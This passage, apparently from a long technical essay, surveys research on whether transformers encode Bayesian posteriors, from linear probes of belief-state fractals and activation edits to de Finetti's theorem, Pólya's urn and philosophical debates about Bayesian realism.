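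A linear probe tests whether this vector contains some quantity in a simple form. For each of many prompts, the researcher records the vector $a$ and computes the true value $b$ of the quantity, such as a posterior. Linear regression then finds the matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ that make

$$b\approx Wa+c$$

as accurate as possible. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

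A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in the vector, so unlike Mikulik and colleagues' translator, it can't do much of the inference itself. A transformer's layers also begin with weighted sums, so later layers can readily use information that a linear probe can read. But with hundreds of numbers to weight, a probe can easily fit a small dataset by chance. Good studies therefore test the probe on new prompts and compare it with probes on untrained networks or probes trained on shuffled answers.

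### A fractal of beliefs

Shai and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to transformers trained on hidden Markov models, whose tokens depend on an unobserved state that changes over time. The posterior over the current hidden state is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, then Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

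$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

The vector $\mathbf 1$ consists of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the token.

Their main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Suppose the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. On arrival in a state, it emits that state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who doesn't know the initial state starts with a belief of 1/3 in each. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The same two letters in reverse order give about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the tokens affects the belief, unlike with the coin.

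Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy towards one corner, and the next token does the same to those copies. There are 6,561 possible histories of eight tokens, and plotting their belief states gives a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at every scale.

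Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe to its final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the probe to 20% of the data, the pattern also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the prompts, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the probe wasn't just forcing high-dimensional data into the expected shape.

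But Mess3 can't show that the transformer stores more than its forecast of the next letter. With the numbers above, if the belief in the first state is $p$, the probability that the next letter is A is $0.114+0.659\,p$. The same formula links the other two letters to the other two states, so anyone who knows the forecast can calculate the belief state. A network that encoded only its forecast could therefore show much the same fractal.

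The source with two random bits followed by their comparison provides a better test. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can reach 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues used a probe to recover these states from the transformer's activations, then measured the distances between them. The distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the recovered distances ($R^2$ = 0.95), while the distances between next-token forecasts accounted for only 31%. The activations therefore distinguish histories that give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones.

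The probe couldn't recover these belief states well from any single layer, and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. They had expected the final layer to lose some of these distinctions, because only the next-token prediction is needed there. But joining the layers also gives the probe more numbers to work with. The result shows that the information is linearly encoded across the layers of the residual stream, but not whether any part of the network brings it together.

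A model doesn't need a linear encoding of belief states to predict well, either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same problem perfectly without one, so training led to one of several possible solutions. They also say they tested only whether the network represents the beliefs, not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

### Several beliefs at once

An exact belief state grows quickly with the number of parts in the source. A source with five parts, each with three hidden states, has $3^5=243$ joint states, and a belief over all of them needs 242 numbers. But if the parts are independent, the joint belief is the product of five separate beliefs of two numbers each, so ten numbers are enough.

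In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five sources in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged each set of five outputs into one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the merged tokens, with no sign that each had five parts. Its residual stream had 120 dimensions in one set of experiments and 480 in another, which would have left room for the full joint belief.

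Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations from about 100 to 11. Representing a separate belief about each source would take 10 dimensions, while representing a joint belief about all of them would take 135. The directions representing beliefs about different sources also became nearly perpendicular, so a change in one belief hardly altered the others.

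At first, the transformers represented the beliefs about the five sources separately, even when this made their predictions worse. In another experiment, a random token sometimes replaced the real one. Because an observer can't tell when this has happened, the beliefs about the sources depend on each other, and the ten numbers are no longer enough to describe them. Early in training, the activations still shrank to about ten dimensions, so the network encoded a simplified version of the posterior that left out this dependence. When the noise was strong, the activations later expanded as the transformer learned some of the dependence.

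These experiments don't test for information beyond the next token because, as with Mess3 alone, each source's summary corresponds one-to-one with the forecast for that source's next output. Also, the remaining two sources belonged to a broader class than hidden Markov models, in which the best summary of the past need not be a probability distribution over hidden states. The probe recovered these summaries too. In general, the theory predicts a vector that is sufficient for prediction, and for some sources that vector is a posterior.

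Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the idea to sources that influence each other. They call these sources agents, and each is a small random machine whose output becomes the other's input. An observer who sees everything the agents send each other can still track beliefs about each agent's hidden state separately, because once the messages are known, one agent's state provides no further evidence about the other's.

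In the main experiment, one agent was a version of Mess3 and the other had two hidden states. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. With the agents' roles swapped, $R^2$ was at least 0.998 after training, but it was already at least 0.83 before training. This is probably because the latest tokens largely determine the belief, and even a random transformer passes those tokens along. A high $R^2$ on its own is therefore poor evidence of learning. The improvement is better evidence, since the unexplained share of the variance fell from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%. With shuffled beliefs, the probes explained almost none of the variance at any stage.

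They then arranged up to five agents in a ring, with each passing its output to the next. With five agents, describing a joint belief could take 59,048 numbers, while describing separate beliefs would take only 40. In practice, both vary mostly along fewer directions. Capturing 95% of the variance in the joint beliefs took 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. Capturing the same share for the transformers' activations took far fewer, always within one dimension of the number for separate beliefs.

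An observer who sees less of the data can need more dimensions to represent its exact beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of agents, with either both agents' outputs visible or one agent's hidden. When the observer can't see what one agent sent, uncertainty about the message links its beliefs about the two agents' hidden states. Exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when both agents' outputs were visible and around 20 when one agent's were hidden. The transformers used 16 on average in the first case and 27 or 28 in the second. This increase appeared in all ten comparisons, but not in a count of only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance. It would be hard to explain if the activations only recorded the visible tokens, since there was less to record when one agent was hidden.

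### When a simpler summary is enough

A network can closely match a Bayesian's forecasts without explicitly representing the posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are prediction tasks with known answers and far too many possible sources to memorize.

In one of these tasks, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rules, and training used only 100,000 of them. A small transformer's predictions for new inputs were on average within 0.0008 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of the exact Bayesian predictions, measured by KL divergence. In another task, the network tracked a different hidden Markov model in each sequence, with the model described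 at the start of the sequence, and the difference was about 0.0001 nats.

A network could achieve the impressive match on the first task without representing a distribution over rules. After ten pairs, the posterior is spread evenly over $10!$, or 3,628,800, rules. The correct forecast gives each unused output a probability of 1/10 and each used one a probability of zero. As long as inputs don't repeat, a network can compute this forecast from just a list of the outputs that have already appeared.

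Agarwal and colleagues also report that, in their transformers, some of the vectors that attention combines lie near a low-dimensional surface. These vectors are arranged by the entropy of the posterior, which measures how much uncertainty remains. A belief of 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in another has the same entropy as the reverse, although the two support different forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, on the hidden Markov models. Its final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Cluster membership could indicate the most likely state without indicating how likely it is. The researchers claim exact inference only for the function from inputs to outputs.

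### The direction of the evidence and its strength

A posterior can also be incomplete in one part of a network and be completed in a later part. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token in each group stands for a cause and the other two for its effects, and each can be positive or negative. The cause is positive half the time. Each effect has the same sign as the cause with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on which of three alphabets the tokens come from. The tokens appear in random order, so the network often has to infer the cause from its effects.

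An ideal predictor can do this by adding up log odds. One positive effect shifts them towards a positive cause by

$$\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and one negative effect shifts them back by the same amount. If $p$ is 0.9, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 9 to 1, and two make them 81 to 1. One effect of each sign leaves them even.

Mohammadpour and Franke found that after attention, one direction in the residual stream encodes whether the evidence favors a positive or a negative cause. This coordinate alone wouldn't distinguish odds of 9 to 1 from 81 to 1. The final layer normalization, which rescales the vector just before the output, takes into account how many of the group's variables have already appeared, and the result approximates the posterior. In this task, for a given alphabet, the favored cause and the number of effects together determine the strength of the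 evidence.

A probe for the full posterior could therefore fail at one point in such a network and succeed a step later. The failure would not mean that the network keeps only the sign of the evidence, just as the final-layer result in Shai and colleagues' transformer did not mean that the model had lost the earlier bits.

Mohammadpour and Franke also tested whether the networks applied this method to cases missing from training. For one alphabet in each network, they left all predictions of the cause from both effects out of training. The networks' errors on these cases were roughly ten times their overall average, but still far below those of a random baseline. The tokens of that alphabet had appeared in training in other arrangements, and the networks had apparently learned that they play the same roles as their counterparts in the other alphabets.

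### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Researchers also intervene on the activations, because decoding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Yan and colleagues removed directions from the activations and measured how much this harmed the model's performance. A stricter test replaces one encoded belief with another and compares the model's predictions with those a Bayesian would make from the new belief.

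Ehrlich and colleagues ran this test on their interacting agents. They first fitted a regression from the beliefs to the activations, the reverse of a probe:

$$h\approx c+\sum_f E_f\,b_f$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $b_f$ is the belief about agent $f$. To change the belief about one agent, they took a new belief $b'_f$ from another sequence and added $E_f(b'_f-b_f)$ to the activations.

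The choice of regression mattered. When Ehrlich and colleagues based the edits on ordinary probes, the edits were often ineffective, because probes sometimes pick up minor directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. For example, a network might contain a strong copy of the belief that its output layer uses and a weak copy that it doesn't. A probe could predict the belief perfectly from the weak copy, but changing that copy would not change the output.

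They measured success by how much an edit closed the gap between the model's original forecast and the target, which was the exact Bayesian forecast with only one agent's belief replaced. If the original forecast had a KL divergence of 0.100 from the target and the edited one 0.002, the edit closed 98% of the gap. Edits closed about that much for both agents in the main experiment. They left out cases in which the old and new beliefs gave nearly the same forecast, since these couldn't show whether an edit had worked.

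They also tried partial edits. Moving the belief halfway gave a forecast close to the Bayesian's for the halfway belief, and at least 16 times closer to that than to the forecast for either the old or the new belief. Such halfway beliefs usually don't correspond to any real history, so the network can't simply have memorized the right forecast for each belief that came up in training. Its forecasts must depend smoothly on the position of the activations.

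The edits worked less well with one type of agent, which emits one of its two symbols only when it returns to its starting state. In one arrangement, editing the belief about this agent closed 90% of the gap, and editing the belief about its partner closed 74%. With the roles reversed, editing the belief about this agent closed 69%, but editing the belief about its partner left the forecast further from the target than no edit at all. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this. A belief may not always be stored in a form that someone can edit independently.

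The successes are also limited evidence, because Ehrlich and colleagues edited the residual stream after the last layer, at the last position. Only the final normalization and the conversion to token scores remained, so the edited belief could not affect how the network would interpret further tokens. For sources like Mess3, in which beliefs and forecasts correspond one-to-one, changing the belief at that point is close to changing the forecast itself.

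One could test whether a network uses a belief for inference by changing it in an earlier layer, feeding in more tokens, and comparing all the later forecasts with the Bayesian's. With a coin, for example, replacing the state after one head and one tail with the state after fifty of each shouldn't change the next forecast. But if the next flip is a head, the probability of heads on the flip after that should be about 0.505 instead of 0.60. In a transformer, the edit would also have to cover earlier positions, because attention could otherwise give later positions access to the original history.

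Mohammadpour and Franke also changed internal states and reported that the effects on the variables' joint probabilities followed Bayes' rule. This is a broader check than testing a single forecast, because it tests whether a changed belief about the cause affects several related predictions consistently.

### From small sources to ordinary text

All these experiments depended on knowing the source. For ordinary text, nobody can write down the hidden states or compute the exact posterior, so there is no true $b$ for a probe to match. Shai and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could store it only in compressed form. The model could compress it by splitting it into separate beliefs, if the hidden causes of text are independent enough.

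Some indirect evidence suggests that language models store more than a forecast of the next token. *Future Lens*, an earlier study cited by Shai and colleagues, found that single internal states of a transformer trained on natural language contain information about several upcoming tokens. Information about more distant tokens was easiest to read from the middle layers. This fits Shai and colleagues' finding that the final layer can lose distinctions that matter only later. But a state could also help predict later tokens because it contains a plan for a common phrase, even if the model weighs no hypotheses about the source.

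A document's topic would be a simpler target. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, each with its own word frequencies, and estimates that mixture from the text. If a linear probe recovered the mixture from a language model's activations, the activations would contain much of what the topic model infers. But the topic model's estimate depends only on which words occur and how often, so a network that roughly counted words would pass the test too, as Mikulik and colleagues' untrained networks passed the test of state similarity. The probe would therefore have to recover the mixture better from the language model's activations than from an untrained network's activations or from the word counts themselves. Even then, a single best mixture doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A posterior would be wide after one sentence and narrow after ten pages, even if the best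 estimate stayed the same.

Ehrlich and colleagues suggest looking for beliefs without choosing a target in advance, and name sparse dictionary learning as a natural candidate method. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active features, drawn from a large set. This suits beliefs less well than it suits properties absent from most texts, such as a mention of a particular city, because a belief about a hidden state is always present and varies continuously. A sparse autoencoder might divide the triangle of beliefs in Mess3 into many small regions, each with its own feature, and hide the fact that they form a single triangle.

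Researchers have found features in sparse autoencoders that are active on most inputs, which doesn't fit the assumption that features are sparse. *Transformers learn factored representations* suggests that some of these features may belong to belief states. To confirm this in a language model, researchers would have to identify the hidden variable that the features track and show that the features change with the evidence by the right amount.

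## Does predicting like a Bayesian mean containing a posterior?

Probes and interventions look for a posterior inside a network. It is also possible to find one from the outside, using nothing but the network's forecasts, provided that they have a property called exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability, whatever its length. The coin predictor with a uniform prior treats its tosses this way. It gives heads, heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/20, and it gives tails, heads, heads, heads the same:

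$$\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24\times\frac35=\frac1{20}$$

A predictor that makes repeated outcomes more likely can assign different probabilities to sequences with the same number of heads. Suppose it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each on the first toss, and then always gives the latest outcome a probability of 2/3 of repeating. Heads, heads, tails has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but heads, tails, heads has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18.

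### Every exchangeable predictor has a prior

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent draws. For coin tosses, this means that the probability of any run with $h$ heads and $k$ tails has the form

$$P(x_{1:n})=\int_0^1\theta^h(1-\theta)^k\,\mu(d\theta)$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over the bias $\theta$. It plays the part of a prior, and the forecasts that follow from it are posterior predictives. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) states the theorem with a unique $\mu$. So anyone who makes exchangeable forecasts forever is committed to exactly one prior over the bias, even if they have never heard of Bayes' rule.

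To see why, suppose we know how many heads a run of tosses contains. Every order is equally likely, so the first few tosses are like tickets drawn from a hat and not put back. If ten tosses contain five heads, the chance that the first two are both heads is 5/10 × 4/9, or about 0.222. If a thousand tosses contain 500 heads, it is about 0.2497. As the run gets longer, the chance approaches 0.25, the value for independent tosses of a fair coin. In the limit, the tosses behave like those of a coin whose bias is the long-run fraction of heads, and $\mu$ is the distribution of that fraction.

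The sequence has to be endless. If a hat holds one red and one blue ticket and we draw both, red-blue and blue-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins gives these probabilities, because the two tickets never match, while any coin, however biased, has some chance of landing the same way twice.

A similar theorem covers sequences in which order matters a little. Aswadi and colleagues use a version by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, which requires two sequences to have the same probability if they start with the same symbol and contain the same number of each transition, as AABA and ABAA do. If the sequence also keeps returning to every symbol, it is a mixture of Markov chains, and the latent variable is the table of transition probabilities.

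Ordinary text satisfies neither condition, since shuffling the words of a sentence usually ruins it. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) therefore apply de Finetti's theorem to larger units, such as documents or question-answer pairs, and don't expect it to hold for tokens. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) apply it to topics, which depend much less on word order than grammar does. They conclude from the theorem that language models should recover a document's mixture of topics, and found that linear probes could decode these mixtures from the models' activations.

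The probes are evidence about what the models encode, but the theorem isn't, because it concerns only the probabilities of sequences and holds for any mechanism that produces them. For example, a table could list the forecast that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make after every history of up to nine tosses, 1,023 entries in all. Its forecasts for the first ten tosses would match the Bayesian's exactly, even though looking up an entry involves no inference. Ye and Namkoong acknowledge this and call their own main observation "tautological".

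### An urn that predicts like a Bayesian

Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a more interesting case than the printed table because it has a memory that changes with the evidence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another ball of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. After $h$ red draws and $k$ blue ones, the urn holds $h+1$ red balls and $k+1$ blue ones, so the probability that the next ball is red is

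$$\frac{h+1}{h+k+2}$$

The coin predictor with a uniform prior makes the same forecast, with red in place of heads. The urn and a coin with a uniformly random bias define the same distribution over sequences, so no amount of data would let us tell them apart.

Yet nothing in the urn at the start corresponds to a bias, since one ball of each color doesn't determine whether the urn will end up mostly red or mostly blue. The fraction of red settles down as the drawing goes on, but at a different value each time. Any particular order with $h$ red and $k$ blue draws has probability $h!\,k!/(n+1)!$, where $n=h+k$, and there are $n!/(h!\,k!)$ such orders. The probability of $h$ red draws in any order is therefore $1/(n+1)$, whatever $h$ is. In 100 draws, for example, drawing no red balls is as likely as drawing fifty. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the fraction of red approaches a uniform distribution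 between 0 and 1, so the urn has the uniform prior that de Finetti's theorem requires. The early draws create the urn's bias, whereas someone picks the coin's bias before the first toss.

We can use the urn to predict a real coin by adding a red ball for each head and a blue ball for each tail. To generate further tosses, we draw from the urn and add balls as usual. A language model similarly treats the prompt and the tokens it has already generated as one text.

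Aswadi and colleagues use a history of 5 ones and 27 zeros. After that history, the urn holds 6 balls of one color and 28 of the other, and the Bayesian posterior is Beta(6,28). The urn's contents are thus the posterior's two parameters, and they are a sufficient statistic for all later tosses. They also determine the forecasts, so swapping one urn for another has the same effect on later forecasts as swapping one posterior for another. The urn would therefore pass the intervention test that one could run on a network's activations.

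There is a good case that the urn represents a posterior, because it holds the posterior's parameters, updates them correctly and predicts from them. The starting balls give the prior, so an urn that begins with three red balls and one blue one has the prior Beta(3,1). But the urn can do very little with this information. It can't output the probability that the bias is above 0.7, and it can't use most other priors. For example, if a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, each head multiplies the odds that it is 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, and no starting set of balls gives the right forecasts. The urn's contents therefore seem related to the posterior, but they don't seem to amount to a general ability to reason about biases.

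### Reading the posterior from simulated continuations

We can use the urn to estimate the probability that the bias is above 0.7, even though the urn doesn't output that probability directly. After one head and one tail, the urn holds two balls of each color. We draw from it for a very long time, record the final fraction of red, restore the original four balls, and repeat. About 22% of the runs end above 0.7, which is the probability that Beta(2,2) assigns to biases in that range. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the urn holds 51 balls of each color, and almost no runs from that starting point end above 0.7.

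Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turned this into a general method. On their view, statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since someone with data on an entire population would know its average exactly. A statistician can therefore fill in the missing data at random many times, using a rule that predicts each item from those before it, and calculate the average of each completed population. The distribution of these averages is the martingale posterior. They build on a theorem of Joseph Doob, which implies that the method gives the usual posterior if the rule is a Bayesian's posterior predictive.

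A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The urn's forecast for red is a martingale. With two balls of each color, the forecast is 1/2, and the next draw changes it to 3/5 or 2/5 with equal probability, which still averages 1/2. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state this property as a requirement that, given the data so far, an item's forecast be the same whether it comes next or many steps later. The forecasts then converge along any simulated continuation, and the current forecast is the average of the possible limits. For prediction, this limit plays the same role as the parameter in an ordinary Bayesian model.

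Exchangeable forecasts always meet this requirement, but so do some others. Suppose we add ten balls instead of one after the second draw. The forecast for red is still a martingale, because the extra balls are red with exactly the forecast probability. But red, red, blue now has probability 1/39, or about 0.026, while blue, red, red has probability 11/78, or about 0.14. No prior over a fixed bias can produce this difference, because a mixture of coins is always exchangeable. Simulation still gives a valid distribution over the long-run fraction of red, which is Beta(2,11) after red then blue and Beta(11,2) after blue then red. Fong and colleagues deliberately allow such rules because they want a method that needs no prior or likelihood. So extracting a distribution that looks like a posterior is no evidence that the predictor obeys Bayes' rule.

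Ye and Namkoong apply the same idea to sequence models. In their example, a model is used to interview a psychiatric patient. The patient's mental state is hard to define and impossible to observe, but the answers to future questions could in principle be observed. If the model simulates the rest of the interview many times, the variation between simulations measures the model's uncertainty about the patient. This requires the questions and answers to be exchangeable, which transformers don't guarantee. In their experiments, Ye and Namkoong got much better approximations to the true posterior by building exchangeability into the attention mechanism, even with a far smaller model.

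Aswadi and colleagues could check the recovered distributions against exact ones for small transformers trained on known sources. Continuations from an empty prompt gave a prior close to the uniform one used in training, and continuations after 5 ones and 27 zeros gave a posterior close to Beta(6,28). Aswadi and colleagues conclude from the two matches that the transformer encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But a Pólya urn would produce the same two distributions, so the matches support a claim about what the transformer predicts without showing how it computes those predictions.

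The method was less conclusive for regression. For prompts from the eight tasks used in training, the recovered posterior closely matched the memorizing predictor's. For prompts from new tasks, it matched neither the memorizing predictor's nor the generalizing predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the transformer differs from both predictors on such prompts or whether its continuations aren't close enough to exchangeable for the method to work. They also leave open whether the method would work on large language models.

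The continuations need to be long, too. If an urn holds $m$ balls at the start of a simulation and we draw $N$ times, the variance of the final fraction of red balls is only $N/(m+N)$ times the variance of the posterior. Recovering 90% of the variance takes 36 draws if the urn starts with four balls, and 918 if it starts with 102. An experimenter who stops early will underestimate the predictor's uncertainty.

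A single forecast can't replace the simulation because it gives only the mean of the posterior, which can be the same after a short history and a long one. The probabilities of two heads in a row, three in a row and so on give the means of $\theta^2$, $\theta^3$ and higher powers, and all these means together determine the posterior because $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Calculating those probabilities requires forecasts after tosses that haven't happened yet, and most of the information about the posterior is in those forecasts. Falck and colleagues similarly point out that simulated paths identify the posterior, although a single step doesn't.

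Aswadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression example. The only observation so far indicates that two unknown weights add up to roughly 1. Under a normal prior, both weights are most likely near 0.5. Under a prior that favors weights of zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but either could be the larger one. Predictors with these priors give the same average, zero, for the first weight minus the second. Zero is also the most likely difference under the normal prior, whereas under the other prior the difference is probably either clearly positive or clearly negative.

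### Which latent variable?

De Finetti's prior is unique only because the theorem requires the latent variable to be a bias, given which the tosses are independent. Without that requirement, quite different latent variables can give the same distribution over sequences.

Suppose that after $n$ tosses, the next one is a fresh toss of a fair coin with probability $2/(n+2)$, and otherwise a copy of an earlier toss picked at random. The probability of heads is then

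$$\frac{2}{n+2}\times\frac12+\frac{n}{n+2}\times\frac hn=\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

which is the same formula again. There is no unknown bias in this account. The unobserved facts are which tosses are copies and what they copy. After two heads, a Bayesian who believes it gives a probability of 1/2 to the second toss being a copy of the first. A Bayesian who believes in a random bias has the posterior Beta(3,1). Both forecast a third head with probability 3/4.

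| | Coin of random bias | Pólya's urn | Copying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable | The bias | None, if we can see the balls | Which tosses are copies, and of what |
| After two heads | Beta(3,1) over the bias | 3 red balls, 1 blue | Probability 1/2 that the second copied the first |
| Forecast for a third head | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Probability of heads, heads, tails, heads | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |

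Attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens directly, so a mechanism like the copying rule may suit it at least as well as one that stores a bias. Finding the expected posterior over the bias by simulation would not show which mechanism the transformer uses.

Text allows a much wider choice of latent variable. One person might describe a model's predictions as inference about a document's topic, and another as inference about its author or the kind of website it came from. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) takes the latent variable to be an entire rule for predicting the next token from any history. This covers every case, but it makes each value of the latent variable a complete predictor. The same distribution over text could then come from a posterior spread over many simple rules or from a posterior entirely on one complicated rule that already averages them.

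A real language model's predictions may not imply a latent variable at all. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, warn that these predictions often aren't exchangeable. They make the predictions closer to exchangeable by shuffling the examples in a prompt and averaging the forecasts over several orders. But any posterior found this way is partly a product of the shuffling and averaging, which happen outside the network.

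### Literal descriptions and useful ones

Susan Wei, in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, describes a transformer trained on sources drawn from a prior as "Bayesian by construction, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior". Her description applies to an idealized network that has fully minimized its loss, and Ortega and colleagues showed that such a network is Bayesian. The claim that it never explicitly represents a posterior is true if it means that the training procedure doesn't build one in, but too strong if it means that training never produces one, because researchers have found linearly encoded beliefs in the activations of small transformers.

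People on internet forums have argued that a language model's "state" should be understood as a summary of the prompt, rather than as a reconstruction of a hidden mechanism like the gears of a clock. A coin has no memory, so the counts of its past heads and tails exist only in the predictor, as a sufficient statistic. By analogy, the model's state would be whatever summary is sufficient for the "language-game" in progress, meaning roughly the kind of exchange the text belongs to. The summary might include that the writer is American, reliable and prone to typos, and that the format is a short forum post.

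That is a good correction to a common picture, and it fits the urn exactly. But it doesn't settle whether there is a posterior, because the full prompt and a posterior over the right latent variable are both sufficient statistics too. The list of attributes is a guess about the form the summary takes in practice, and only experiments on the activations can test it.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the human mind for years. In many perceptual tasks, people combine evidence much as a Bayesian would, and some researchers infer that the brain carries out Bayesian calculations. Michael Rescorla defends realism, the view that well-confirmed Bayesian models are approximately true descriptions of mental activity, much of it unconscious. He argues that realism explains more than instrumentalism, the view that the models are only tools for prediction. Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in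 the Brain*, favor an instrumentalist attitude for now, because the models don't yet describe mechanisms. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, add that Bayesian models are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than their rivals.

The urn forecasts perfectly without calculating over possible biases, so we can't infer a system's mechanism from its performance alone. But a realist can reply that the urn works for only one family of priors. A person told that the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 can combine this with the tosses they have already seen, whereas the urn would have to be replaced. A system that adapts to new priors and new kinds of evidence as a Bayesian should, without retraining, gives much better grounds for realism than one that makes good forecasts in a single setting.

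*Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* argues that this debate conflates two distinctions. A model can describe only the relation between inputs and outputs, or also the mechanism that connects them, and a person can take either kind of model literally or treat it as a tool. For example, "The transformer's forecasts equal the posterior predictive for this prior" can be literally true or false, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Someone who accepts it needn't be an instrumentalist or think that the activations contain a posterior.

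A system can also be Bayesian by drawing samples from a posterior instead of storing probabilities. The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater have proposed that the brain does this without ever calculating the probabilities. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, contrast two kinds of neural code. In one, activity at a given moment encodes how probable that activity is under each possible state of the world, which gives a posterior when combined with a prior by Bayes' rule. In the other, the activity consists of samples from the posterior.

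Generating many continuations from a language model resembles what the sampling view describes. Each continuation settles on one long-run fraction of heads, and the collection of fractions approximates the posterior. But the randomness comes from the program that picks the tokens, and a researcher has to run the model many times to collect the fractions. The model has no access to the other continuations while it generates one, so sampling does not give it a posterior to use.

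### What would count as representing a posterior

Neuroscientists have to decide what counts as a representation whenever they claim that some brain activity represents a face or a direction of movement. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims under four headings. Let $s$ be the feature and $r$ the activity. Entropy, $H$, measures how much a quantity varies, and mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Then

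$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad\text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

Sensitivity is 1 if the activity fully reveals the feature $s$, and specificity is 1 if the activity varies only when $s$ does. Invariance means that other features don't affect the activity while $s$ stays the same, and functionality means that later processing uses the activity.

These measures distinguish a posterior from a mere copy of the prompt. Take ten tosses of a coin with a uniformly random bias, and let $s$ be the posterior. The eleven possible posteriors are equally likely, so $H(s)$ is about 3.46 bits. The contents of an urn score 1 for both sensitivity and specificity. A complete record of the tosses also has a sensitivity of 1, but its entropy is about 8.45 bits, so its specificity is only 0.41. The record isn't invariant either, because reordering the tosses changes it but not the posterior.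 A transformer's full activation vector would fail in the same way because it carries other information, so the measures are more useful for particular directions within the vector.

The result depends on which other features the researcher considers. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, activity that responds only to color will seem to represent ripeness. The researcher can avoid this mistake by including ripe green apples. When looking for a posterior, the most obvious confound is the next-token forecast. The researcher can rule this out by including histories with the same forecast but different posteriors, such as coin-flip histories with one head and one tail and others with fifty of each.

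A posterior also differs from ripeness, which is a fact about the world. Walker and colleagues stress that uncertainty belongs to an observer and depends on how the observer thinks the world generates the evidence. They add that an observer might track a full distribution or only a summary, such as its standard deviation. A researcher who finds no posterior in a language model may therefore have assumed the wrong latent variable or prior, or the model may keep only a summary.

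Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a representation in a language model as a belief, though they have in mind beliefs about whether sentences are true. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, which means it should obey the laws of probability and give the same answer when a sentence is rephrased. It should be uniform, which means the same method of reading it should work for every subject. Finally, the model should use the representation in deciding what to output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. They reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text, since tracking the truth may help it predict well.

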